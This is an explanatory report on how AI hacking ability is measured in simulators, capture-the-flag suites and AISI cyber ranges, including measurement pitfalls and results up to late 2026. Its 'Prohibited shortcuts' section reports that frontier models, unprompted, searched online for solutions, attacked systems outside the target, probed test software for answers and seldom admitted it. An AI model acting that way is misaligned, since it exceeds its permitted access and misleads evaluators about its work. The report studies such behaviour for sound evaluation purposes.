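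CybORG includes both attackers and defenders. It was designed to work either as a simulator or through emulation, meaning that real operating systems and services run on virtual machines. It is the basis for the CAGE Challenges, a series of competitions in automated defence. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, describe the second challenge, which took place entirely in simulation. On each turn, the attacker can:

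- wait;
- look for machines on a subnetwork;
- look for services on a machine;
- exploit a service;
- gain higher privileges on a machine;
- disrupt a critical server.

The defender receives an observation of the network before each move. It can then wait, inspect a machine, set up a decoy service, remove an attacker who has ordinary access, or restore a machine to a known state. It loses points every turn for each machine on which the attacker has privileged access, and also for restoring a machine.

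### What a high score means

A defender can score well in a simulator with behaviour that would be useless on a real network. Claypoole and colleagues analysed the defenders that finished first and third in the second CAGE Challenge, running each through 9,000 simulated episodes. About 56% of the winner's moves were attempts to remove an attacker, but only 0.26% of all its moves were attempts on a machine where the attacker had the kind of access that removal can end. The scoring didn't penalise the other attempts, although constantly interfering with machines on a real network might disrupt legitimate work.

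The attackers in the challenge followed fixed rules and wasted many moves. Between 40% and 45% of their attempts to gain higher privileges were on machines where they already had them. Defenders with high scores had therefore beaten weak opponents. An attacker's score also depends on its opponents, so a high score against a predictable defender could greatly overstate the attacker's ability.

Shaikh and colleagues trained attackers for the fourth CAGE Challenge, in which five defenders work together. A language model set the attacker's strategy, and a reinforcement-learning program chose each action. During training, the attacker earned 0.2 points for discovering a machine, 0.5 for scanning it, 5 for gaining ordinary access, 3 for gaining full control and 5 for disrupting it. On these rewards alone, an agent that discovered and scanned 20 machines without breaking into any would earn 14 points,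 slightly more than the 13.7 it would earn for taking one machine through every stage.

Other rewards can change this comparison. The attacker also earned 8 points for its first break-in on a defended subnetwork, and 1 point for each action that matched the language model's instructions. If it followed those instructions at all 500 steps of an episode, it could earn 500 points from that alone. Rewarding small steps helps an agent learn, but it makes the total reward a poor measure of the harm the agent could do. The number of machines it captured, or how often it reached its goal, would be more informative.

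Shaikh and colleagues found that language models working alone could not sustain multi-stage attacks in this simulator. But they cite an earlier study in a different simulator, NetSecGame, in which language models with no special training matched or beat reinforcement-learning agents in most scenarios. The two studies used different models and networks, so the simulator may not be the only reason the results differ. Neither result can establish which type of agent is better at hacking in general.

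### The virtualisation and modelling gaps

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a simulator and a real network into two gaps. The virtualisation gap concerns how faithfully the environment reproduces the network, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap concerns what the environment lets an agent observe and do, how the agent's turns correspond to real time, and which outcomes earn rewards. Emulation narrows the virtualisation gap but can leave a large modelling gap, since an agent that must choose from five fixed actions is limited to those five even when the machines are real.

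Both gaps can make a task too easy. An agent may learn to exploit a quirk in the simulator that no real network has. Many simulators also make attackers and defenders take turns, which gives a slow defender a chance to respond after every move. On a real network, an attacker could take several steps before the defender noticed anything. Turn-taking therefore makes defenders look better than they are and can make attackers look less capable.

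A poor model can also make a task harder than the real one. Some simulators, for instance, reduce everything a defender sees about a machine to a single yes-or-no signal. In the earlier scan example, a positive report raised the probability of a vulnerability from 30% to 66%. If a simulator drops the details that help an agent recognise false reports, and the rate of false reports rises from 20% to 50% as a result, the same positive report raises the probability only to 44%. A simulator that reveals the machine's true state makes the task easier instead, because the agent can be certain whether the vulnerability exists.

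Hicks and colleagues identify several other sources of artificial difficulty for defensive agents that also apply to attackers. Unless designers exclude actions that are impossible in the current situation, agents waste training time on them. An agent can't learn the value of an action whose effects never appear in later observations. A fixed number of steps prevents an agent from learning strategies that take longer, although some real intruders wait months before attacking.

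### From simulation to running machines

Researchers can find out how much these gaps matter by training an agent in a simulator and testing it on running machines. They have done less of this work on attacking agents than on defending ones. Shaikh and colleagues report that most existing work concerns defence, and they cite a survey of more than 160 papers on AI agents in security that found only eight using reinforcement learning or a related method.

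NASimEmu is an environment for attacking agents with the same interface in simulation and emulation, so one agent can run in both. Hicks and colleagues recommend it as an example of good practice because its developers checked the simulated attacks against emulated machines. Such a check can show whether the simulated actions have realistic effects. But because the interface is shared, the agent also chooses from the same list of actions in the emulator, so success there would not show that it could work without the list.

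The other transfer studies here tested defenders, so they are only indirect evidence about attackers. Hicks and colleagues describe a British defence programme that moved a defender from a simulator, PrimAITE, to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The transfer had some success but required a lot of engineering.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours in each test. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine, cut it off from other subnetworks or wait. It lost points for machines the attacker controlled and for machines its own actions made unavailable.

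Nyberg and colleagues trained one defender on accurate alerts and another with a 1% rate of false alarms and a 1% rate of missed attacks. They compared both with a simple rule that reacted to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience reading security logs. The table gives average scores when simulated office workers were also using the network. Scores closer to zero are better.

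| Defender | Attacker taking a direct route | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |
| No action | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Trained with errors in its alerts | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Simple rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | −13,205 | −14,270 |

The defender trained on accurate alerts did worse than no defender. It was good at limiting what the attacker captured, but it shut down or isolated so many machines that the disruption outweighed the benefit. Adding a few errors to its training cut its losses against the direct attacker by more than half. Even this training had fewer errors than the test network, where the false-alarm rate was 1.7% without office workers and 3.3% with them.

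The scoring also affected the ranking. Doing nothing scored well against the direct attacker because that attacker captured few valuable machines, while shutting machines down carried a large penalty. Nyberg and colleagues calculated that the direct attacker's damage would have to count for about 30% more before any automated defender was worth using against it. The human scores are less certain because only three people faced the direct attacker and two faced the other.

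*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the modelling gap by changing only the format of a defender's logs. It recorded the same 11 events, five of them malicious, in three formats. Two rule-based defenders detected all five malicious events in every format. In two formats, both defenders also traced all five to the program responsible. In the third, one defender traced only three, because the format stored programs and their network connections in separate records. The other defender joined the records and traced all five. The experiment was tiny, but it shows that changing the presentation alone can make an agent look less capable, and that a detection score can show none of the difference.

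Simulators may also leave out the work of turning raw data into useful observations. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested language models as defenders on live networks and found that raw logs arrived 3.7 times faster than the best model could process them. They built separate software to reduce the logs to a short list of warning signs, which is closer to what a simulator already provides. With this software, their defence system also worked unmodified on a second network with a different layout and different industrial equipment. They warn that simulated actions take effect exactly as specified, whereas a defender on a real network may not learn that a response has failed until its next check.

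Attackers also have to deal with unreliable information, so one trained on perfect scans might waste time on machines that aren't vulnerable. But some of the confusion on a real network helps the attacker. Nyberg and colleagues found that adding office workers raised the direct attacker's damage from 816 points to 1,435 against the defender trained on accurate alerts. They suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alarms. A simulator without ordinary users would omit that advantage and could understate the attacker's chances.

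## Capture-the-flag suites

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks began as puzzles in contests for human hackers, where teams earn points by finding a hidden string, the flag. Researchers collect these puzzles into suites because a program can check a flag instantly. Most simulators limit agents to a fixed list of actions, but in CTF tasks agents type real commands and read real output. The targets, however, are much smaller than a network.

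### How a task works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level contests. Each task has a description, some starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. In one task, the target is a website that requires one-time passwords. The agent receives a copy of the site's code containing a dummy flag. The real flag is on a server that the agent can reach only over the network, so the agent must find a weakness in the copy and use it against the server.

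The scaffold runs the model's commands on a Linux machine, one per step. In the original tests, each model had 15 steps per task and could see only its last three responses and their results. It scored 1 if it submitted the right flag or the flag appeared anywhere in the output, and 0 otherwise.

To record partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into questions, such as which file contains the weakness. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 46.8% on these questions but solved only 10% of the tasks when it wasn't given them. The gap somewhat overstates how much partial progress the 10% figure misses, because the questions also guide the agent towards the answer.

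Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took in its contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without the questions, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

Comparisons with human teams depend heavily on how long the contest runs. In June 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in a contest with about 180 teams. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

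### What the format gives away

Every Cybench task comes with a script that solves it. Zhang and colleagues run these scripts automatically to check that the tasks still work, since an agent might otherwise fail only because a server was down. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it also guarantees that every task has a solution, so an agent never wastes effort on a machine that has no weakness.

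The narrow scope of a CTF task removes the work of choosing a target. An agent that can break into 80% of vulnerable machines scores 80% on a suite where every machine is vulnerable. Suppose it instead faces a network of 50 machines, only one of them vulnerable, and has time to examine ten. If it picks them at random, it has a 20% chance of examining the vulnerable one and a 16% chance of breaking in. Its chances would be better if it had clues about which machines are neglected, or if more of the machines were vulnerable.

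In a comparison described by SC Media, AI agents solved nine of ten web puzzles with clear targets. In a real investigation with a wider scope, an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding the weakness. A human analyst found a management page with a default password and had full access in about five minutes. The agent struggled to find the right place to look, which a CTF task largely provides, though a single case can't establish how often this happens.

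An agent can also recognise success by finding the flag, which usually has a distinctive format. An intruder looking for trade secrets would have to judge which of thousands of documents mattered. Scoring in Cybench is especially lenient because an agent gets credit for a flag that appears in its output even if the agent doesn't notice it.

### Cybench then and now

Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant for years. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on a 35-task version, as did Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, the company no longer considered the suite informative about its best models.

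Other setups still produce much lower scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The median model recovered the flag in only 36% of its Cybench attempts. Each attempt had a $3 spending limit, and in at least one the agent could not reach its target server. Differences in the setup probably explain most of the gap, so a low Cybench score is weak evidence that a current model lacks the skills.

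### Reproducing real vulnerabilities

Other suites replace puzzles with accidental flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks built from flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found the flaws, and the developers had repaired them. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The median task involves 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

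CyberGym has no flag. The evaluator runs the agent's input p on the program from before and after the repair, with added checks that stop the program if it misuses memory. The score is

S(p) = [p crashes the old version] × [p does not crash the repaired version]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Nobody planted the flaws in CyberGym, but the agent still knows that one exists and usually has a hint about where it is. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description of the flaw, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9% to 3.5%. CyberGym also stops well short of a break-in, because turning a crash into control of a machine takes further work. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests that work with 898 tasks, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks that cover finding, triggering and repairing flaws.

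The best CyberGym score in the 2025 study was 22%. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. Ding and Wu then checked whether the model's inputs had triggered the intended flaws. In 89 tasks, the model had triggered a different flaw that the developers had also repaired between the two versions, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Excluding these 99 passes lowered the score to 78.8%. An AI model made many of these judgements, so the exact figure is uncertain.

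The correction matters more for claims about reproducing a particular flaw than for claims about hacking ability, because those 89 inputs still triggered real flaws and an attacker rarely cares which flaw works.

CyberGym's scoring rule can also hide ability. Ding and Wu judged the materials inconsistent in 22.4% of the tasks, most often because the repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description. An agent that triggers such a flaw crashes both versions and scores zero. During the original tests, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest versions, and manual checks traced them to nine previously unreported flaws. The rule counts finding such a flaw as a failure, although it is arguably a greater achievement than reproducing a known one.

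### AISI's suite and time horizons

AISI divides its own CTF suite into four levels by the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks need less than a year, and expert tasks typically need more than ten. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI averaged five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

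AISI also uses a suite of short, self-contained tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. These estimates apply only to tasks like those in the suite.

AISI based its method on the work of METR, a research non-profit that fits a falling curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

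P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 1 and the model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The choice of threshold can therefore greatly change the reported time horizon for the same model.

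In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. But the first estimate used results going back to early 2023, while the second used only those since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

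AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Errors in these times affect the time horizons and the doubling time differently. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, progress would look faster than it was. This is a real possibility, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them.

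The newest models in AISI's analysis exceeded what these tasks could measure. Even with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without failures to show where success starts to fall, raising h always improves the curve's fit, so the data give no upper limit for h. Because the longest task was 12 hours, AISI could tell that both models had beaten the earlier trend but not by how much.

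A model can have a perfect record on the longest tasks and still fail some expert ones. AISI's levels depend on the experience a task requires, and a task that needs a rare insight may not take long. The 73% also came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it does not contradict the later result.

AISI's figures also depend on the scaffold. Two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on another set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Comparing a new model in a better scaffold with an old model in a simple one would therefore overstate how much the models had improved.

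### People with chatbots and agents working alone

The research organisation RAND tested the same challenges in two very different ways. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attack sequences, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The differences were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI.

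The participants had eight hours for the challenges. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

Newer models are only part of the explanation. In the trial, a person had to decide what to ask, carry out the advice and report the results, whereas Claude Code ran the commands and read the results itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which studied 41 people at a live contest, found that novices' weak prompts limited the help they got from AI. A chatbot trial can therefore greatly understate what the same model could do as an agent.

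Refusals also held the participants back. Half of those with AI access had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up messages. Claude Code finished every challenge with simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

The operators were different too. RAND's own researchers ran Claude Code and stepped in when a process hung. They knew the challenges had solutions and had no reason to become discouraged. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems plausible, but a trial with novices would be better evidence.

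The machines may not always have been in their original state either. One model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The reported times and costs may therefore be lower than they would have been from a clean start.

RAND's results leave little doubt that this combination of model and software could solve the challenges, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. To find out, RAND could run the 2025 models as agents or give new participants the 2026 models as chatbots. If the older models did well as agents, much of the apparently new ability would have existed a year earlier, hidden by the trial's format.

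### Memorised answers and exposed flags

Contestants often publish solutions to CTF tasks, so a model may have seen them in training. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a task's description without the program they were supposed to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the tasks from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9%. These percentages are consistent with 2 and 7 tasks out of 27. On tasks from the harder NYU-CTF suite, no model produced an exact flag, and at most 3.3% of answers were partial matches. Some partial matches may have been good guesses.

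Benkraouda and colleagues also took tasks that three models had already solved, changed the names or reworded the descriptions, and ran them again. Success fell by at most 5 percentage points on picoCTF and by 7.7 to 30 points on NYU-CTF. The larger drops could mean that models had relied on familiar names, but they could be partly due to chance. Each model had only one attempt at each version, and the test included only tasks it had solved the first time. A model that solves a task half the time would often fail the second attempt even if nothing had changed.

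Tasks in live contests are new, so they have no published solutions. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a benchmark on which agents scored 14.4% on a reused suite and 6.3% on live contests. Memorized solutions may explain some of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. Web access had a clearer effect, raising one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%. Several of the flags that agent submitted came from public solutions.

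Wang and colleagues found no significant evidence of memorisation in CyberGym when they compared flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. There were only 142 newer flaws, so the difference could be chance.

Flags left visible may be a bigger problem than memory. Milner and colleagues examined the records of 1,056 successful attempts across four suites, using AI judges and human checks. In 72.9% of them, the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% showed no evidence of either. Of these, 151 involved a flag that was already exposed and only 17 involved memory or an outside source.

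The unsupported share was highest on Cybench, at 31%. One example was Robust CBC, the suite's hardest task, which took the first human team almost 25 hours to solve. Its flag was exposed, and all six models obtained it without carrying out the intended attack, so their success was not evidence that they could carry it out.

Agents recovered the flag in about 76% of all usable attempts. The rate falls to about 55% if only recoveries with an observed attack count as successes, and to about 64% if those with confirmed reasoning count too. The 64% figure is fairer, since working out an answer is a legitimate way to solve many cryptography puzzles. The judgements behind both corrected rates are imperfect. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of those that it was not.

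### Prohibited shortcuts

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined had tried prohibited shortcuts in some of its hacking tests without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for answers.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

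| Model | Attempts that included a prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates count attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked, so subtracting them from the models' scores would be a mistake. The rates are also minimum estimates, because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried a shortcut.

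AISI reads the records of its tests by hand before publishing results, and to its knowledge no successful shortcut has inflated a published score. Evaluators who check only the flag would miss such shortcuts. Asking the models whether they broke the rules would not be enough, since they described their prohibited actions as wrong less than half the time. Shortcuts seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

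A prohibited shortcut can still be evidence of hacking ability. A model that breaks into the testing system, for example, has attacked a real system that nobody designed as a puzzle. That success shouldn't count towards the task, but discarding it altogether would omit evidence of a skill that an attacker could use. Finding a published solution, by contrast, shows little about how a model would handle a new target.

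### Saturation and the case for keeping CTF suites

For leading models, the most serious weakness of older CTF suites is now saturation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Similar scores near the maximum are poor evidence of similar ability, and the two models did differ on AISI's cyber ranges.

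A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's puzzle-solving skill exceeds the hardest puzzle, and it can still overstate the model's chance of breaking into a real company's network because of exposed flags or guaranteed solutions. Raising the token cap corrects an underestimate of that skill, but the model still doesn't have to choose a target. Inflated scores are probably the larger concern for predicting autonomous attacks on real networks, because every task supplies a suitable target and none requires the agent to stay hidden.

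CTF suites still have practical advantages over more realistic tests. A full CyberGym run cost about $3,000 per model in 2025, and evaluators can repeat it from the same starting files without recruiting people or rebuilding a network. AISI estimates trends from its short tasks because it has many of them with human completion times, whereas it had only two cyber ranges. Benkraouda and colleagues point out that researchers can also change a puzzle's surface details without changing its difficulty, which would be much harder with a whole network.

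Older suites are also useful for smaller models that still fail many of the tasks. A model that can't solve simple puzzles with a good scaffold and a generous budget is unlikely to manage a long intrusion alone, so developers could use CTF suites to decide which models need more expensive tests. The 36% median on Cybench is a reason to be careful about using them to rule models out, because an unreachable server or a tight spending limit can make a capable model look harmless.

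## Cyber ranges with many machines

A CTF task usually ends when an agent breaks into one target, but on a cyber range that is one step in a longer attack across a network. AISI at first adapted public CTF challenges and later began building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the CTF challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI wanted ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The two ranges it reported on in spring 2026 had realistic network layouts but lacked defensive tools.

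An agent on a range has to decide which machine to attack next, and its steps depend on one another. A password from one machine may be useful only on another machine several hours later, and the agent may get stuck if it loses track of it. Mistakes also set an agent back further than they do in a short puzzle. If it misreads a scan early in a long attack, it may spend hours building on the error before anything visibly fails, and must then find where it went wrong.

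### From single steps to a complete attack

As the earlier seven-stage example showed, small chances of failure at each step add up over an attack. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, and the first failure ends the attack, it has about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of completing the attack.

This calculation can be far too pessimistic, because a failed step rarely ends a real attack. If the agent can try each step a second time, and the second try is independent of the first, a 95% chance becomes 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. Over 32 steps, the difference is enormous:

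| Chance at each step | All 32 steps, one try at each | All 32 steps, up to two tries at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | More than 99% |

Second tries help less when the agent lacks a necessary skill. Suppose half of the 5% chance of failure at each step comes from bad luck and half from the chance that the agent can't do the step at all. A second try at each failed step then raises the chance of a complete attack from 19% to about 44%, and unlimited tries add less than one percentage point.

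Other routes through the network help in a similar way, but how much they help depends on where they meet. With two separate 32-step routes and a 19% chance on each, the agent has a 35% chance of completing at least one. If it can switch between the routes at every step, its chance is 92%, the same as with second tries.

A 95% score on single steps could therefore mean a 19%, 44% or 92% chance of completing the attack. Evaluators have to run the whole attack to find out which figure is closest.

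### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its builders arranged its weaknesses into a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

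In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

The average makes Mythos Preview's progress look steadier than it was. It completed every step in three of its ten attempts, and those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.6 averaged.

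Very different agents could complete almost the same average number of steps. One that stopped at step 22 in every attempt would average 22 without ever taking over the network. Another that finished seven of ten attempts and failed immediately in the other three would average slightly more than 22. Counting full solves separates these two agents, but not an agent that always fails at the first step from one that always fails at the last.

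Failures seem to have been concentrated at a few hard steps, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. If agents were equally likely to fail at every step, and any failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would normally come with about two full solves in ten attempts, and an average of 22 with four or five. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, had no full solves, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, had three.

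The more useful measure depends on the attacker. Full solves are more useful for judging an attacker who needs control of the whole network, but a criminal who only wants some files might get them halfway through the attack.

Neither measure shows why an agent stopped. AISI notes that an agent may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Its overall result on the range matched that of Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released only four months before it. Difficulty with long attacks could explain the larger gap on the range, although AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Evaluators could investigate by starting GLM-5.2 just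 before the step where it stalled, with the earlier work already done. If it then succeeded, a missing skill is probably not why it stalled.

A low success rate is less reassuring to a defender when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. Many attackers could afford several attempts at those prices. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

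Later in the spring, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. These differences could be partly luck. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

If the improvement in Mythos Preview was real, it may have required only a small gain at each step. In the simple chain model, a 30% success rate for the whole chain corresponds to a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% rate corresponds to 98.4%. Detecting that change with single-step tasks would take a great many attempts. Long chains magnify small differences in reliability, which makes them useful for comparing strong models but can also make a modest improvement look like a new ability.

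### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. An agent has to get through ordinary IT systems first. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April got stuck in the IT sections and failed to complete the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

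The chance of solving the range is a product of two parts:

P(solve) = P(complete the IT part) × P(complete the industrial part, having reached it)

If an agent never completes the IT part, its attempts provide no information about the second probability. The agent might be hopeless with industrial equipment or very good at it, so anyone who takes the failure as evidence that industrial systems are safe could greatly underestimate the agent.

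AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At most ten attempts reached the industrial part, so the model completed that part in at least 30% of the attempts that reached it. The true rate could be lower or much higher because there were so few attempts.

Any range with a fixed sequence has this weakness, because only attempts that complete the earlier steps test the last one. Evaluators who care most about the industrial part could start some agents inside it, but those runs would not test the complete attack.

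### Zero Energy

Mythos Preview's success meant AISI needed harder tests. In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then developed several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range so far. The range represents the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route to the goal. They spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test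 in five hours* (2026).

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI normally uses to limit help with hacking, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what users of the public versions could get them to do.

| Model | Solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
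| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 of its runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable here but not that it would never fail. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of solving the range 12 times in a row.

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, about a third of the median time and cost. The median better indicates what an attacker should expect from one attempt, but the best run matters more to a company deciding how quickly its security team must respond, because a single fast intrusion may do serious harm.

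Some news coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

The successes are more impressive because nobody had planted a series of weaknesses for the models to follow. As with FrontierCyber, the lack of a planted route also makes failure harder to interpret. But the two Astra models showed that a way through existed, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence that it was less capable than they were under the conditions of the test. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

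AISI was particularly struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its ranges before. A planner limited to a list of known exploits could not have done this.

The earlier ranges may have hidden this ability in other models, however. The builders of The Last Ones supplied weaknesses that an agent could exploit in sequence, so it had less reason to do original research. Mythos Preview did not show such behaviour there, but that is weak evidence that it couldn't have. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is more informative because all three models faced the same range.

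Zero Energy is already saturated for the Astra models. Their success rates are identical, although GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 36% as long and cost about 39% as much to solve the range. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't show how close it came. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so the results don't provide a precise rate of progress. AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy, which would allow a direct comparison with Anthropic's models.

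### An accidental head start

Thesis9 reports that a misconfiguration let the Astra models reach more internal systems from the start than AISI had planned. The models had no usernames or passwords, but AISI describes their starting position as "assumed compromise", like that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

The runs therefore don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The mistake may have let them skip the hardest part of the attack, or only a few hours of work. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed, so the range was not easy even with the extra access. AISI's next version will distinguish between the two possibilities by testing one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold.

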